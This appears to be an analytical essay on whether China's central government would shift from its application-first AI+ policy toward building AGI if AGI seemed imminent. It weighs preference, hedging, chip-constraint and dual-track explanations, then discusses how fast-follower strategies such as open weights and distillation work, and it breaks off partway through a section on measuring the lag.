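# Would China turn to building AGI if it appeared imminent?

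## What would it mean for China to pivot to AGI?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), but they describe its purpose differently. Several leading US companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. China's central government talks mainly about using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and offices. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described Chinese officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. This application-first posture, which ranks the use of AI across the economy above being first to AGI, is easy to defend while AGI looks distant. It is less clear whether, and how fast, Beijing's priorities would change if US laboratories seemed close to AGI.

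The heads of those laboratories already say AGI is near. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted an equivalent of AGI (he dislikes the term) within 12 to 24 months, and in February Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI "a near-term thing". Johanna Costigan, a writer and editor, cites both in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments on China's 15th Five-Year Plan, and adds that plenty of people reject such forecasts. If Amodei is even roughly right, China will face the question of whether to pivot by about January 2028, midway through a plan that Beijing has already written and that runs to 2030. The prospect is alarming partly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes an American view that progress accelerates rapidly once someone reaches AGI,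 and that the first company or country to get there gains a decisive economic and military advantage.

Definitions of AGI vary. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) uses the looser definition given above, human level or better across most cognitive tasks. American Affairs requires an autonomous system that outperforms expert humans in virtually every domain. A system could meet the first definition well before the second, so a Chinese official who hears that AGI is near would need to know which definition the speaker meant.

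Until recently, "superintelligence" meant AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* already applies the new term to China, using it for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. An American official who mentions Chinese "super intelligence" may therefore mean only ordinary AI.

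Three more terms recur. Compute is the computing power that developers need to train and run AI, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A fast follower lets a leader bear the cost of discovery, then quickly copies or adapts the result. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, in the DigiChina forum, notes that observers often describe Chinese laboratories this way. A government that hedges keeps open the option of pushing for AGI later without bearing the full cost now. From outside, it looks much like a government content to be a fast follower, since both support good models and neither spends what it would take to be first.

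### A term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI, tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能), can also mean just general-purpose AI, and specialists disagree about which meaning is more common, even within a single institute. In a note to their English version of Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), an interview with the dean of Peking University's AI institute, translators for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose "general purpose" because, they said, Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI and not one that resembles human cognition. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also of CSET, told Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence* that Chinese authors use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses. Context sometimes settles the meaning. Zhu wants a system that finds its own tasks and decides by its own values,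 which sounds much closer to AGI than the translators' label suggests. Context doesn't settle it in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which has half a sentence about exploring development paths for tongyong rengong zhineng, at the end of a line on agents and embodied AI. In the DigiChina forum, Costigan translates the phrase as "general-purpose AI", while Paul Triolo of the Asia Society translates it as "artificial general intelligence". A post about the same half-sentence on the web forum LessWrong was titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026), and a commenter objected to the translation.

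### The AI+ initiative

The AI+ initiative is the fullest statement of the application-first approach. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, released its "Opinions" on the initiative in August 2025. They cover science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Much of the detail concerns practical uses the State Council wants for AI, including crop breeding, medical diagnosis, elder care, classroom teaching, disaster warning and public tendering.

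It also set targets for the penetration rate of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents, which is to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society", a goal with no number attached. The State Council did not define penetration, so it is unclear whether 70 percent refers to firms, households or devices. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats the figures as aspirations meant to show Party cadres and companies where to direct their efforts. Local officials seem to have understood them that way. In its own AI+ plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the Chongqing Municipal Government promised to pass 70 percent by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80 percent by 2027.

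AGI is not among the goals of the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), and the term tongyong rengong zhineng does not occur in the Chinese original under either of its meanings. Only one of the fourteen items is about improving AI models, with four sentences on basic theory, model architecture, more efficient training and better evaluation. Some of the other items would still be useful to an AGI project, such as the calls for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters and for "unconventional approaches" to developing leading researchers.

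It is less clear how much to read into the omission. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a panel at Davos in 2026 that the Opinions mention neither AGI nor chips, but that the government understands the importance of both (Geopolitechs, *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*). He was right about AGI but wrong about chips, which the ninth item mentions by name. Still, his broader point that the omission doesn't imply indifference seems sound. The Opinions are instructions to ministries and provinces, and a leadership with private views about AGI would have little reason to include them there.

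Other central texts mostly fit the same pattern. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the Five-Year Plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, though the mention is only half a sentence. The Government Work Report, released the same month, sets tasks for a single year and does not mention AGI. Costigan infers that officials regard AGI as a longer-term goal. On 9 October 2026, the Party and the State Council jointly issued guidelines on advanced technology that keep AI+ in place. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) reports that the guidelines also threaten to hold officials accountable for major losses from blind investment.

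All of that is on record, but the leadership's ultimate goal has to be inferred. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* draws the opposite conclusion from many of the same documents.

### Who decides

"China" can mean several actors in this discussion, and they do not all want the same thing.

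The Party leadership, headed by Xi Jinping and the Politburo, a body of 24 senior Party, state and military figures, sets direction. Five-year plans begin with the Party rather than the government. Xi (2025), in *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, presented the Party's recommendations for the current plan himself, about five months before the national legislature approved it. In 2023 the Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to take direct charge of science policy, though the Ministry of Science and Technology does much of the commission's daily work. The commission would be a natural body to oversee an AGI programme. It publishes little, so outsiders know more about its mandate than about its decisions.

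The State Council turns direction into national policy. It made the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, coordinator of AI+, and told every ministry and locality to carry it out under Party leadership. Ministries then write the plans for their own sectors, usually in groups. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) carries the names of eight central bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is listed first, the internet regulator, the Ministry of Education and the agency that supervises state-owned companies. Each has its own constituency, and a sudden turn to AGI would deprive some of them of resources that AI+ now promises.

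Provinces and cities spend a good deal of the money. According to American Affairs, they compete for AI companies with vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting compute, because local officials earn promotion through visible results in sectors the central government has marked as strategic. Some also reward specific results. Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, pays developers 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry.

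The laboratories are mostly private companies, and some of their leaders, including those at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, say openly that they are pursuing AGI. They do not necessarily know what the government intends. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that laboratory leaders at a Shanghai AI conference in the summer of 2026 said they were under no official pressure to stop releasing their models openly, even as the press reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

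So many Chinese actors are involved in AI that someone is pursuing almost every strategy. American Affairs concludes that the central government has not yet settled on one approach and is tolerating several. Some founders and city programmes have had AGI ambitions for years, but those ambitions do not amount to a national pivot. The harder question is whether the central government would pivot, because only it can make the other actors give something up.

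### Words, resources, organisation

A pivot would be a decision by China's central government to visibly shift computing power, people and money from other goals to building AGI. The shift away from other goals matters because, while budgets grow, Beijing can expand everything at once, and a large new computing cluster is as useful to hospitals and factories as to an AGI project. Priorities become clear only when officials take chips or researchers from one use and give them to another.

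A decision to pivot could appear at three levels. The first, and the easiest to change, is official language, such as a Politburo statement, a line in a plan or a numerical target. The second is resources, which would change if China actually redirected chips, electricity, researchers and budgets. The third is organisation, meaning who gives the orders, and in particular whether some body gains the power to pool the laboratories' staff and compute and to overrule ministries and provinces that object.

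In 2023, China's official language on AGI changed more than its allocation of resources. In late April, the official summary of a Politburo meeting urged attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the first time such a summary had promoted it. Within weeks, the Beijing municipal government produced two policy documents. It planned a "compute partnership" between Alibaba's cloud subsidiary and a local supercomputing centre, to pool and subsidise computing power for the city's developers of large models, and a "data partnership" with nine initial members. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, saw a clear policy shift. The language had shifted, and some resources were to follow, but these were one city's subsidies to companies that continued to run themselves. Heide reports no national reallocation of compute and no new chain of command.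 Two years later, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI without mentioning AGI, as Chan points out in his newsletter High Capacity, and that August the State Council left the term out of AI+.

The same caution applies to the language of mobilisation. The guidelines of October 2026 invoke the new whole-nation system (新型举国体制), the Party's term for concentrating state, academic and company resources on a chosen technology, but they apply it to "landmark products" in general. The phrase doesn't amount to a change of organisation until someone names the technology, the body in charge and the laboratories that must take part. China could also move chips and people to AGI before changing its language, and a leadership that wanted to build AGI without alarming Washington would have good reason to do so.

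## Is the focus on applications a preference, a hedge or a constraint?

China's central government may be putting applications first because it simply wants the economic benefits, because it is waiting to see whether AGI is real before funding it, or because it lacks the chips for anything more ambitious. It may also be pursuing AGI already, alongside applications, in which case it would not need to change course. All four explanations fit what Beijing is doing today, but they imply different responses if AGI looked close.

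### Four hypotheses

If the focus on applications is a settled preference, China's leaders want higher productivity, better public services and stronger manufacturing, and they consider AGI remote, vague or irrelevant to those goals. News that AGI was close would interest them, but mostly because it would give Chinese companies a better product to copy and use.

If the focus on applications is a hedge, China's leaders think AGI might matter enormously but don't know whether or when it will arrive, so they keep enough good laboratories, researchers and chip factories to join in late. Of the three explanations, this one predicts the sharpest change of course, because leaders would be keeping that capacity to use once the value of AGI became clear.

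The constraint hypothesis is that China would already be pursuing AGI if it had the chips. American export controls have restricted its access to the best AI chips since 2022, and a country can do well at practical applications with weaker ones. If this is right, news about AGI wouldn't change much, since China already has the motive, but a large new supply of chips would.

Finally, China may already be pursuing both AGI and applications. If so, imminent AGI would bring more money and compute to existing programmes, and outsiders would see growth rather than a change of direction.

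| Hypothesis | If AGI looks close and chips stay scarce | If chips become plentiful and AGI still looks distant |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Applications stay first; companies copy and deploy the new systems | Most new chips run models for industry, services and government |
| Hedge | Beijing takes chips and researchers from other uses and pushes for AGI | Most new chips go to applications, with a larger reserve for training |
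| Constraint | Little changes, apart from a more urgent search for chips | Laboratories begin much larger training runs at once, with state backing |
| Dual track | Existing AGI programmes grow | Applications and AGI programmes both grow |

These explanations are easier to tell apart if only one condition changes at a time. If AGI looked close and chips became plentiful in the same year, China would put far more compute into AGI whether it had been hedging, constrained or pursuing a dual-track strategy, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

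The four hypotheses here are about the central leadership, because a laboratory founder can feel held back by a lack of chips while central planners are content with applications.

### The case for preference

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. The advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough. Top leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target, and it is unclear whether they want it. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, the leaders want to move the economy away from low-cost exports and expect widespread use of AI to help.

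Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also point to Beijing's response when Chinese models improved. They judge that two models from 2024, Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, matched the best Western ones. Beijing then put more effort into adoption, whereas a government eager for AGI might have started a national project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large investment resembling the Manhattan Project. Beijing was also promising private companies more freedom, and a law in April 2025 strengthened their rights.

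If AGI seemed near, one half of this argument would weaken more easily than the other. The advisers doubt that AGI is close, and new evidence can change their minds quickly. If leaders put applications first because of that advice, they may well stop when the advice changes. The wish for a different kind of economy is more deeply held, but even that could lead them to pursue AGI if they came to see it as the fastest way to build such an economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke claim only that China is not racing at present, and their evidence supports that claim much better than it would support a forecast.

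Some of the doubt has lasted. In *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition*, Lu (2026) argues that AGI timelines are generally too optimistic and that continued heavy spending on chips without a breakthrough will cause lasting problems. Lu is an academic at Tongji University in Shanghai, so this is evidence about the climate of opinion, not about the leadership's views.

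Kyle Chan, writing for Brookings, says Chinese companies are competing over efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products instead of AGI. DeepSeek's V3.2 model saves computing power by using sparse attention, which weighs only selected parts of a long text at each step. Chan reports that the model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute, although training on the outputs of American models may explain some of the performance of Chinese systems. Moonshot developed a reasoning model that saves memory by storing its numbers in a compact four-bit format. Most leading Chinese developers give their models away and sell services around them, and Chinese manufacturers are putting AI into cars, phones, delivery drones and humanoid robots.

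Chan attributes this pattern to both necessity and policy, so not all of his evidence points to preference. The work on efficiency looks like a response to scarcity. In the Davos discussion that Geopolitechs transcribed, Moonshot president Zhang Yutong said her company knew from its first day that it could not simply add compute, and that it had built models comparable to those of leading laboratories with 1 percent of their resources. Robotics, by contrast, would make sense for China even if chips were abundant, because the country makes hardware cheaply and in great quantities. Caixin's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026) extends this reasoning to the whole strategy, which relies on a huge home market and a broad manufacturing base.

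On the same Davos panel, Gong Ke said the AI+ initiative leaves out AGI because the government's emphasis is on using AI to create value in production and daily life, and on moving from chat to products and services. He singled out raising domestic consumption, which is weak, as an important aim. All these reasons would still hold if AGI were close. But Gong also said that the government understands AGI's importance. If it does, and still leaves AGI out of its main AI programme, the focus on applications could just as easily be a hedge as a preference.

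### The case that AGI is already a goal

In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, rejected the view that China puts applications first. It called AGI a top-priority project and argued that breakthroughs in general models and deployment across the economy are the two inseparable parts of Beijing's strategy. Deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs give China control of its own technology and open a path to AGI. On this view, officials who praise applications are not giving AGI a lower priority.

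Jamestown traces the goal of building AGI through documents and speeches. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed systems with strong powers of generalisation as a research aim, and in 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore the uncharted parts of the field. Beijing, Anhui, Inner Mongolia and Shanghai later began programmes or competitions under the name tongyong rengong zhineng ("general artificial intelligence"). In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI. Jamestown takes this as tacit endorsement of AGI, though Xi didn't use the term.

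The argument often depends on reading general statements about AI as statements about AGI. The clearest case is Jamestown's interpretation of a June 2025 meeting at MIIT, where officials called for coordinated development of "general large models" (通用大模型) and industry-specific ones. Jamestown concluded that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But a general large model is a large model that isn't built for one industry, like the models behind ordinary chatbots.

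The 15th Five-Year Plan is good evidence that the two terms mean different things, because its drafters used them in consecutive sentences. They first encourage exploration of paths towards tongyong rengong zhineng, then call for general large models and industry-specific models to develop in step. They treat the models as something China already has and tongyong rengong zhineng as something it has yet to find its way to. The sentences would make little sense together if the terms meant the same thing.

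Even the full term can refer to products already on sale. CCID (2025), a research institute under MIIT, used it in slides about an existing industry and illustrated that industry's growth with the world market for large language models. The Plan's half-sentence is somewhat closer to AGI in the American sense than CCID's usage is, because it mentions exploring a path, which nobody needs to do for a product already on the market. It could still mean only a more mature general-purpose system.

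Other steps in the argument are even weaker. Jamestown calls the AI+ targets "AGI-linked", but they concern the spread of smart devices and agents, and the link to AGI is Jamestown's own interpretation. It also quotes the term tongyong rengong zhineng (general artificial intelligence) from the 2017 plan, but shortly afterwards says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not yet use the term.

In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Jamestown presents this as a sign that the Party-state considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. But Baidu's head, Robin Li, has said that the most powerful AI today is far from AGI, and by the same logic his remark would show that the Party agrees with him. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so Wu has a commercial reason to predict a future that needs a lot of it.

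Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that subsidies and procurement rules make it profitable for firms to follow official priorities before anyone orders them to. This would explain why a company might echo the state, but it gives no reason to think the state shares the beliefs of a company's chief. Wu's remark does show that the Party lets a prominent executive talk about superintelligence in public.

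The best evidence for a dual track is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which Song-Chun Zhu founded in 2020 with support from the city government and two central ministries. According to BIGAI's brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), the institute and Peking University set up a national key laboratory for general AI in 2023. In the same year Zhu launched a programme to train researchers in the field, with the Education Ministry's backing. In 2024 BIGAI unveiled Tongtong, a virtual little girl that it calls the world's first general intelligent agent.

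Central bodies have supported research under the AGI label for years, which would be surprising if Beijing cared only about applications. But a government can support a research institute without making its subject a national goal. The Five-Year Plan also backs nuclear fusion and planetary exploration, and few people would call either Beijing's top priority. A modest AGI programme is what we would expect if Beijing were hedging. The evidence supports a weak form of the dual-track hypothesis, in which the state pays for some AGI research, but not Jamestown's stronger claim.

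### A verdict from early 2025

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged the disagreement in early 2025 as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer cited the Politburo's mention of tongyong rengong zhineng in 2023 and a People's Daily article by Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote that the world was moving from weak to strong AI. The Skeptic replied that the bureaucracy had interpreted the Politburo's words rather modestly. MIIT made AGI a focus of a funding round, but grouped it with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

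The two also argued about money. The Bank of China had announced 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI over five years. The Skeptic calculated that this came to $28 billion a year, spread over robotics, new materials and many other areas. Stargate, the American data-centre venture, planned to spend $100 billion a year on computing power for AGI.

The Believer and the Skeptic disagreed about whether a lack of chips explained China's focus on applications. The Believer said that China would build giant clusters if export controls let it get the chips. The Skeptic answered that China had enough chips for several such clusters but had scattered them among many small ones. If anyone with money or power really believed AGI was near, the Skeptic argued, they would have started pulling the chips together.

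ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. It also criticised the question, because founders, investors and officials in China want different things. It warned that the field was moving fast, and that the answer could change if the government or major investors began to centralise resources radically while changing their public tone.

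Part of the Skeptic's case is out of date. It argued that Chinese start-ups were short of money, since none of the major ones, except perhaps DeepSeek, was worth more than $3.3 billion. Zhipu and MiniMax have since listed their shares, as Paul Triolo notes in the DigiChina forum. The listings concern investors, but two texts from 2026 allow a fresh check on government policy.

### The Five-Year Plan

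AI is far more prominent in the March 2026 Plan than in the 2021 plan. Martin Chorzempa, also in the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions, compared with six in 2021. Yet Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Both descriptions seem fair, since the Plan has a great deal about AI but very little about AGI.

The plan's strongest language of mobilisation is about technologies other than AI models. In the chapter on original innovation, which begins with the new whole-nation system, the planners promise unconventional measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, which are listed first, and in machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears in the next section as one of several frontier technologies, beside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy.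 The tasks there are AI chips, software, model architecture, research on interpretability and decision-making, and the governance and security of data.

The half-sentence on tongyong rengong zhineng is in a later chapter, on computing power, algorithms and data. Two other items in that chapter would be useful to an AGI programme. The planners want to organise research on algorithms more flexibly, around specific tasks and across fields. They also raise the possibility of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, but the Chinese verb is 论证, to examine whether something is justified, so they are proposing a study and have not yet decided to build. In the same chapter, they expect valuable applications to drive improvements in models. Jamestown had expected more prescriptive targets for compute and model capability in the short run, but the chapter has no numerical target for either.

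In the next chapter, on AI+, the planners do write about seizing the commanding heights, but they mean those of industrial applications. GMF's *China’s Next Technology Push* likewise interprets the whole document as putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation.

A short passage on brain science lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" (in English translation) as one research task among many. This is closer to AGI than anything in AI+, and it resembles the Beijing city government's 2023 measures, which sought new paths to AGI through brain-inspired and embodied systems. Some Chinese planners who take AGI seriously may therefore expect it to come from a different approach than the large language models of American laboratories.

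The five-year plan gives AGI half a sentence. In the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one contributor argued that this will commit state resources, because top-level plans usually feed into the promotion criteria of provincial leaders. That is reasonable for five-year plans in general, but an order to "explore" gives an ambitious provincial leader few measurable results to aim for, while AI+ sets percentage targets with dates.

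In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan calls the wording prudent, since rejecting the possibility of AGI would be almost as extreme as insisting that it is imminent. This is close to describing a hedge. But a leadership with a settled preference for applications might also use this wording to keep its researchers happy without sacrificing anything else.

### Yu Xiaohui's article

In May 2026 Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately Grasping the Frontiers and Competitive Landscape of AI") by Yu Xiaohui, head of CAICT, a state think tank on information technology. Yu (2026) describes AI in bolder terms than the planners did. He writes that AI has reached or exceeded human level in some fields and is moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution" (自主进化).

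Yu's evidence for "self-evolution" does not show AI improving itself, though the term on its own sounds like recursive self-improvement. Yu points out that developers now release new versions of the top models within weeks instead of months, and that models have grown to trillions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

Yu then draws the reassuring conclusion that, because everything moves so fast, leading Chinese companies and research teams can often match or overtake key technologies within one or two iteration cycles. Any hedge depends on an assumption like this one. If a follower can catch up in weeks or months, being first isn't worth much, and a leadership that believes this has little reason to pay for it. But this conclusion is hard to reconcile with talk of self-evolution, since an AI that really improved itself might help its owner pull away from followers.

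Yu also accepts that bigger inputs still produce better models, but he sees diminishing returns and concludes that efficiency matters more than before. He cites DeepSeek, which reached top performance at low cost. This view is convenient for a country short of chips, and it is hard to know how much the shortage has shaped it. A constraint that lasts for years can become a preference, because people come to believe in what they had to do anyway.

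The caution about Wu applies here too, though less strongly. Yu runs a state body, and Qiushi belongs to the Central Committee, so the article shows which views are acceptable near the centre, but not that Xi holds them.

The two texts are consistent with ChinaTalk's verdict on government policy. The tone has changed slightly, in that a five-year plan now includes AGI, or something like it, but neither text shows any sign of a radical centralisation of resources to build it.

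### Why present behaviour cannot settle the question

All four hypotheses predict heavy spending on applications and chips now, so another chip factory or AI+ pilot in a hospital is almost no help in identifying the motive. A government that prefers applications needs chips to run them, and one that is hedging needs chips in case it decides to push for AGI. A government short of chips will invest in making more and use the ones it has for practical applications in the meantime. A government on a dual track needs chips for both goals. In every case, applications also bring in revenue and data. Yu, for instance, expects industrial use to produce high-quality data that will improve the models.

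Measures to save compute are ambiguous in the same way, because they could be a response to scarcity or an effort to avoid waste. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that export controls pushed China's planners to get more out of the hardware the country already has, for example by sending work to underused data centres. She adds that more efficient infrastructure will benefit China whatever happens with the controls.

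Official statements of restraint also can't establish on their own whether China is racing. Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Central Science and Technology Commission, has said that China will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition. ChinaTalk's Skeptic took this as evidence that China was not racing, while the Believer dismissed it as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming the Americans.

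Cases in which Beijing had a real choice are more informative. According to the Skeptic, it favoured facial recognition, surveillance, autonomous driving and industrial automation in 2017 and 2018. The American chip controls began only in 2022, so chip scarcity cannot have created the interest in applications, though it may have strengthened it. This is only modest evidence against the constraint hypothesis, because ChatGPT was still years away and it would have been odd for any government to organise its AI policy around AGI at the time.

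More recently, after the United States relaxed its controls on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Beijing restricted imports to favour its own chip industry, as Chan reports for Brookings. A leadership that badly wanted AGI soon, and thought only a lack of chips stood in its way, would presumably have bought as many as it could. The restrictions therefore count against constraint as an explanation of the central government's behaviour, but constraint could still explain the behaviour of the laboratories, which are bound by the decision.

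The import limits are consistent with both a preference for applications and a long-term hedge. Leaders who expect to need large amounts of compute eventually, and who do not trust Washington to keep selling it, might accept fewer chips now in return for a domestic industry later. That trade makes sense only if they expect AGI to be some way off, because a chip industry that matured in the 2030s would be too late to help if AGI were a year or two away.

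The constraint hypothesis and the strong form of the dual track look least likely for the central government. Preference and hedge are much harder to separate, because they would lead to different actions only if leaders believed AGI was close, and there is no public sign so far that they do. In the Five-Year Plan, leaders committed to carrying out AI+ in full.

If Beijing decides to build the ultra-large computing clusters, how it uses them could provide some evidence. Renting them out in small portions to hospitals, factories and start-ups would fit a preference for applications. If it instead reserved one for a single laboratory's training run while AGI still looked distant, that would revive the case for a constraint or a strong dual track. Distinguishing a hedge from a preference would require a striking advance in the United States while the supply of chips on offer stayed the same.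 If Beijing then dropped its import limits and sent the foreign chips to two or three laboratories, the most likely explanation would be that its view of AGI had changed.

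## When does following the leader stop paying?

If Yu Xiaohui is right that Chinese teams can catch up within an iteration cycle or two, following suits China well. A follower can build what worked without repeating the leader's failed experiments. This strategy makes sense as long as copying takes far fewer resources than discovering and a delay of a few months does little harm. Both conditions have roughly held in AI so far, but either could fail as AGI gets closer.

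### How followers keep up

Much of what a follower needs is public. Researchers publish papers, talk to one another and change jobs, and engineers can often rebuild a method from a few hints once they know it works. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories also had their own reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

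Hiring brings in knowledge that nobody has written down. But researchers move in both directions, and American companies pay more. Epoch estimates that early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, save followers more work. Chinese companies make many of the best ones and can build on each other's, but American companies can build on them too. Graylin recalls in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the US company Cursor presented a coding model as its own when it had adapted Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Because leaders copy too, Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

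Distillation helps followers more. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which cheaply transfers some of the stronger model's abilities. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the smaller model scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent, so a developer can't shrink the model indefinitely without losing much of the ability. The method doesn't need much data. Epoch reports that about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

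Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes this distillation as large-scale theft and says it is part of the reason Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in the claim. Epoch AI, which has less at stake, guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A distilled model may also do well on the tests its developers had in mind and worse elsewhere. It probably still needs reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to reason well across many kinds of task. The follower has to build and pay for that training itself.

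Time also helps followers, because better methods and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching a given level of capability. The prices users pay give a rough idea of the effect. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model released four months later, cost $6.12. The difference was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at $0.28. These are advertised prices for running the models, which depend on profit margins as well as technology, so they are weak evidence of training costs.

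Even so, following takes money and time. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they are not just copying the leaders' methods. A follower that understood every detail of a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months.

### Branwen's bear case

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The State of Chinese AI* (November 2024) that this kind of following would keep China permanently behind. He called this an extreme bear case and said he didn't necessarily believe it too strongly, since China was far away and he knew no Mandarin.

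Branwen thought export controls had left China's best chips scattered in small lots, so no company could easily gather enough for one very large training run. Chinese companies instead refined and imitated existing models, which was safer because someone else had already shown that the idea worked. But imitations excited few customers and investors, so there was little money for anything bolder. He expected China to match each American achievement only after the frontier had moved on, and each round to be harder than the last. A keen research group can match a model trained on 128 chips, but matching one trained on a million might take a commitment that he didn't see at Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent. He expected this pattern to continue even if the United States lifted its controls.

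Branwen invited readers to check his argument after 6, 12 and 18 months by asking whose research everyone was imitating, where the best AI data centre was, and whose model they used for their hardest work. The 18 months ended in May 2026. He was right that China would stay behind. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capability index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and open-weight models still trailed in May 2026. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said the gap may be widening.

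His view of demand has held up less well. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, agree that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the excitement about it in January 2025. But they judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Graylin notes that four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's figures overstate the Chinese models' share of overall use, because most people who use Claude reach it another way. Branwen treated permanent second place as a sign of failure, but a government that mainly wants cheap, capable AI across its economy may be quite satisfied to be a few months behind.

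### How large is the lag?

The lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a leading US model and first appearing in a Chinese one. Few researchers measure exactly that. Epoch AI has compared Chinese models with American ones, but only up to December 2025. Its May 2026 figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own set of benchmarks, while AISI looked only at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's work, has two newer estimates.

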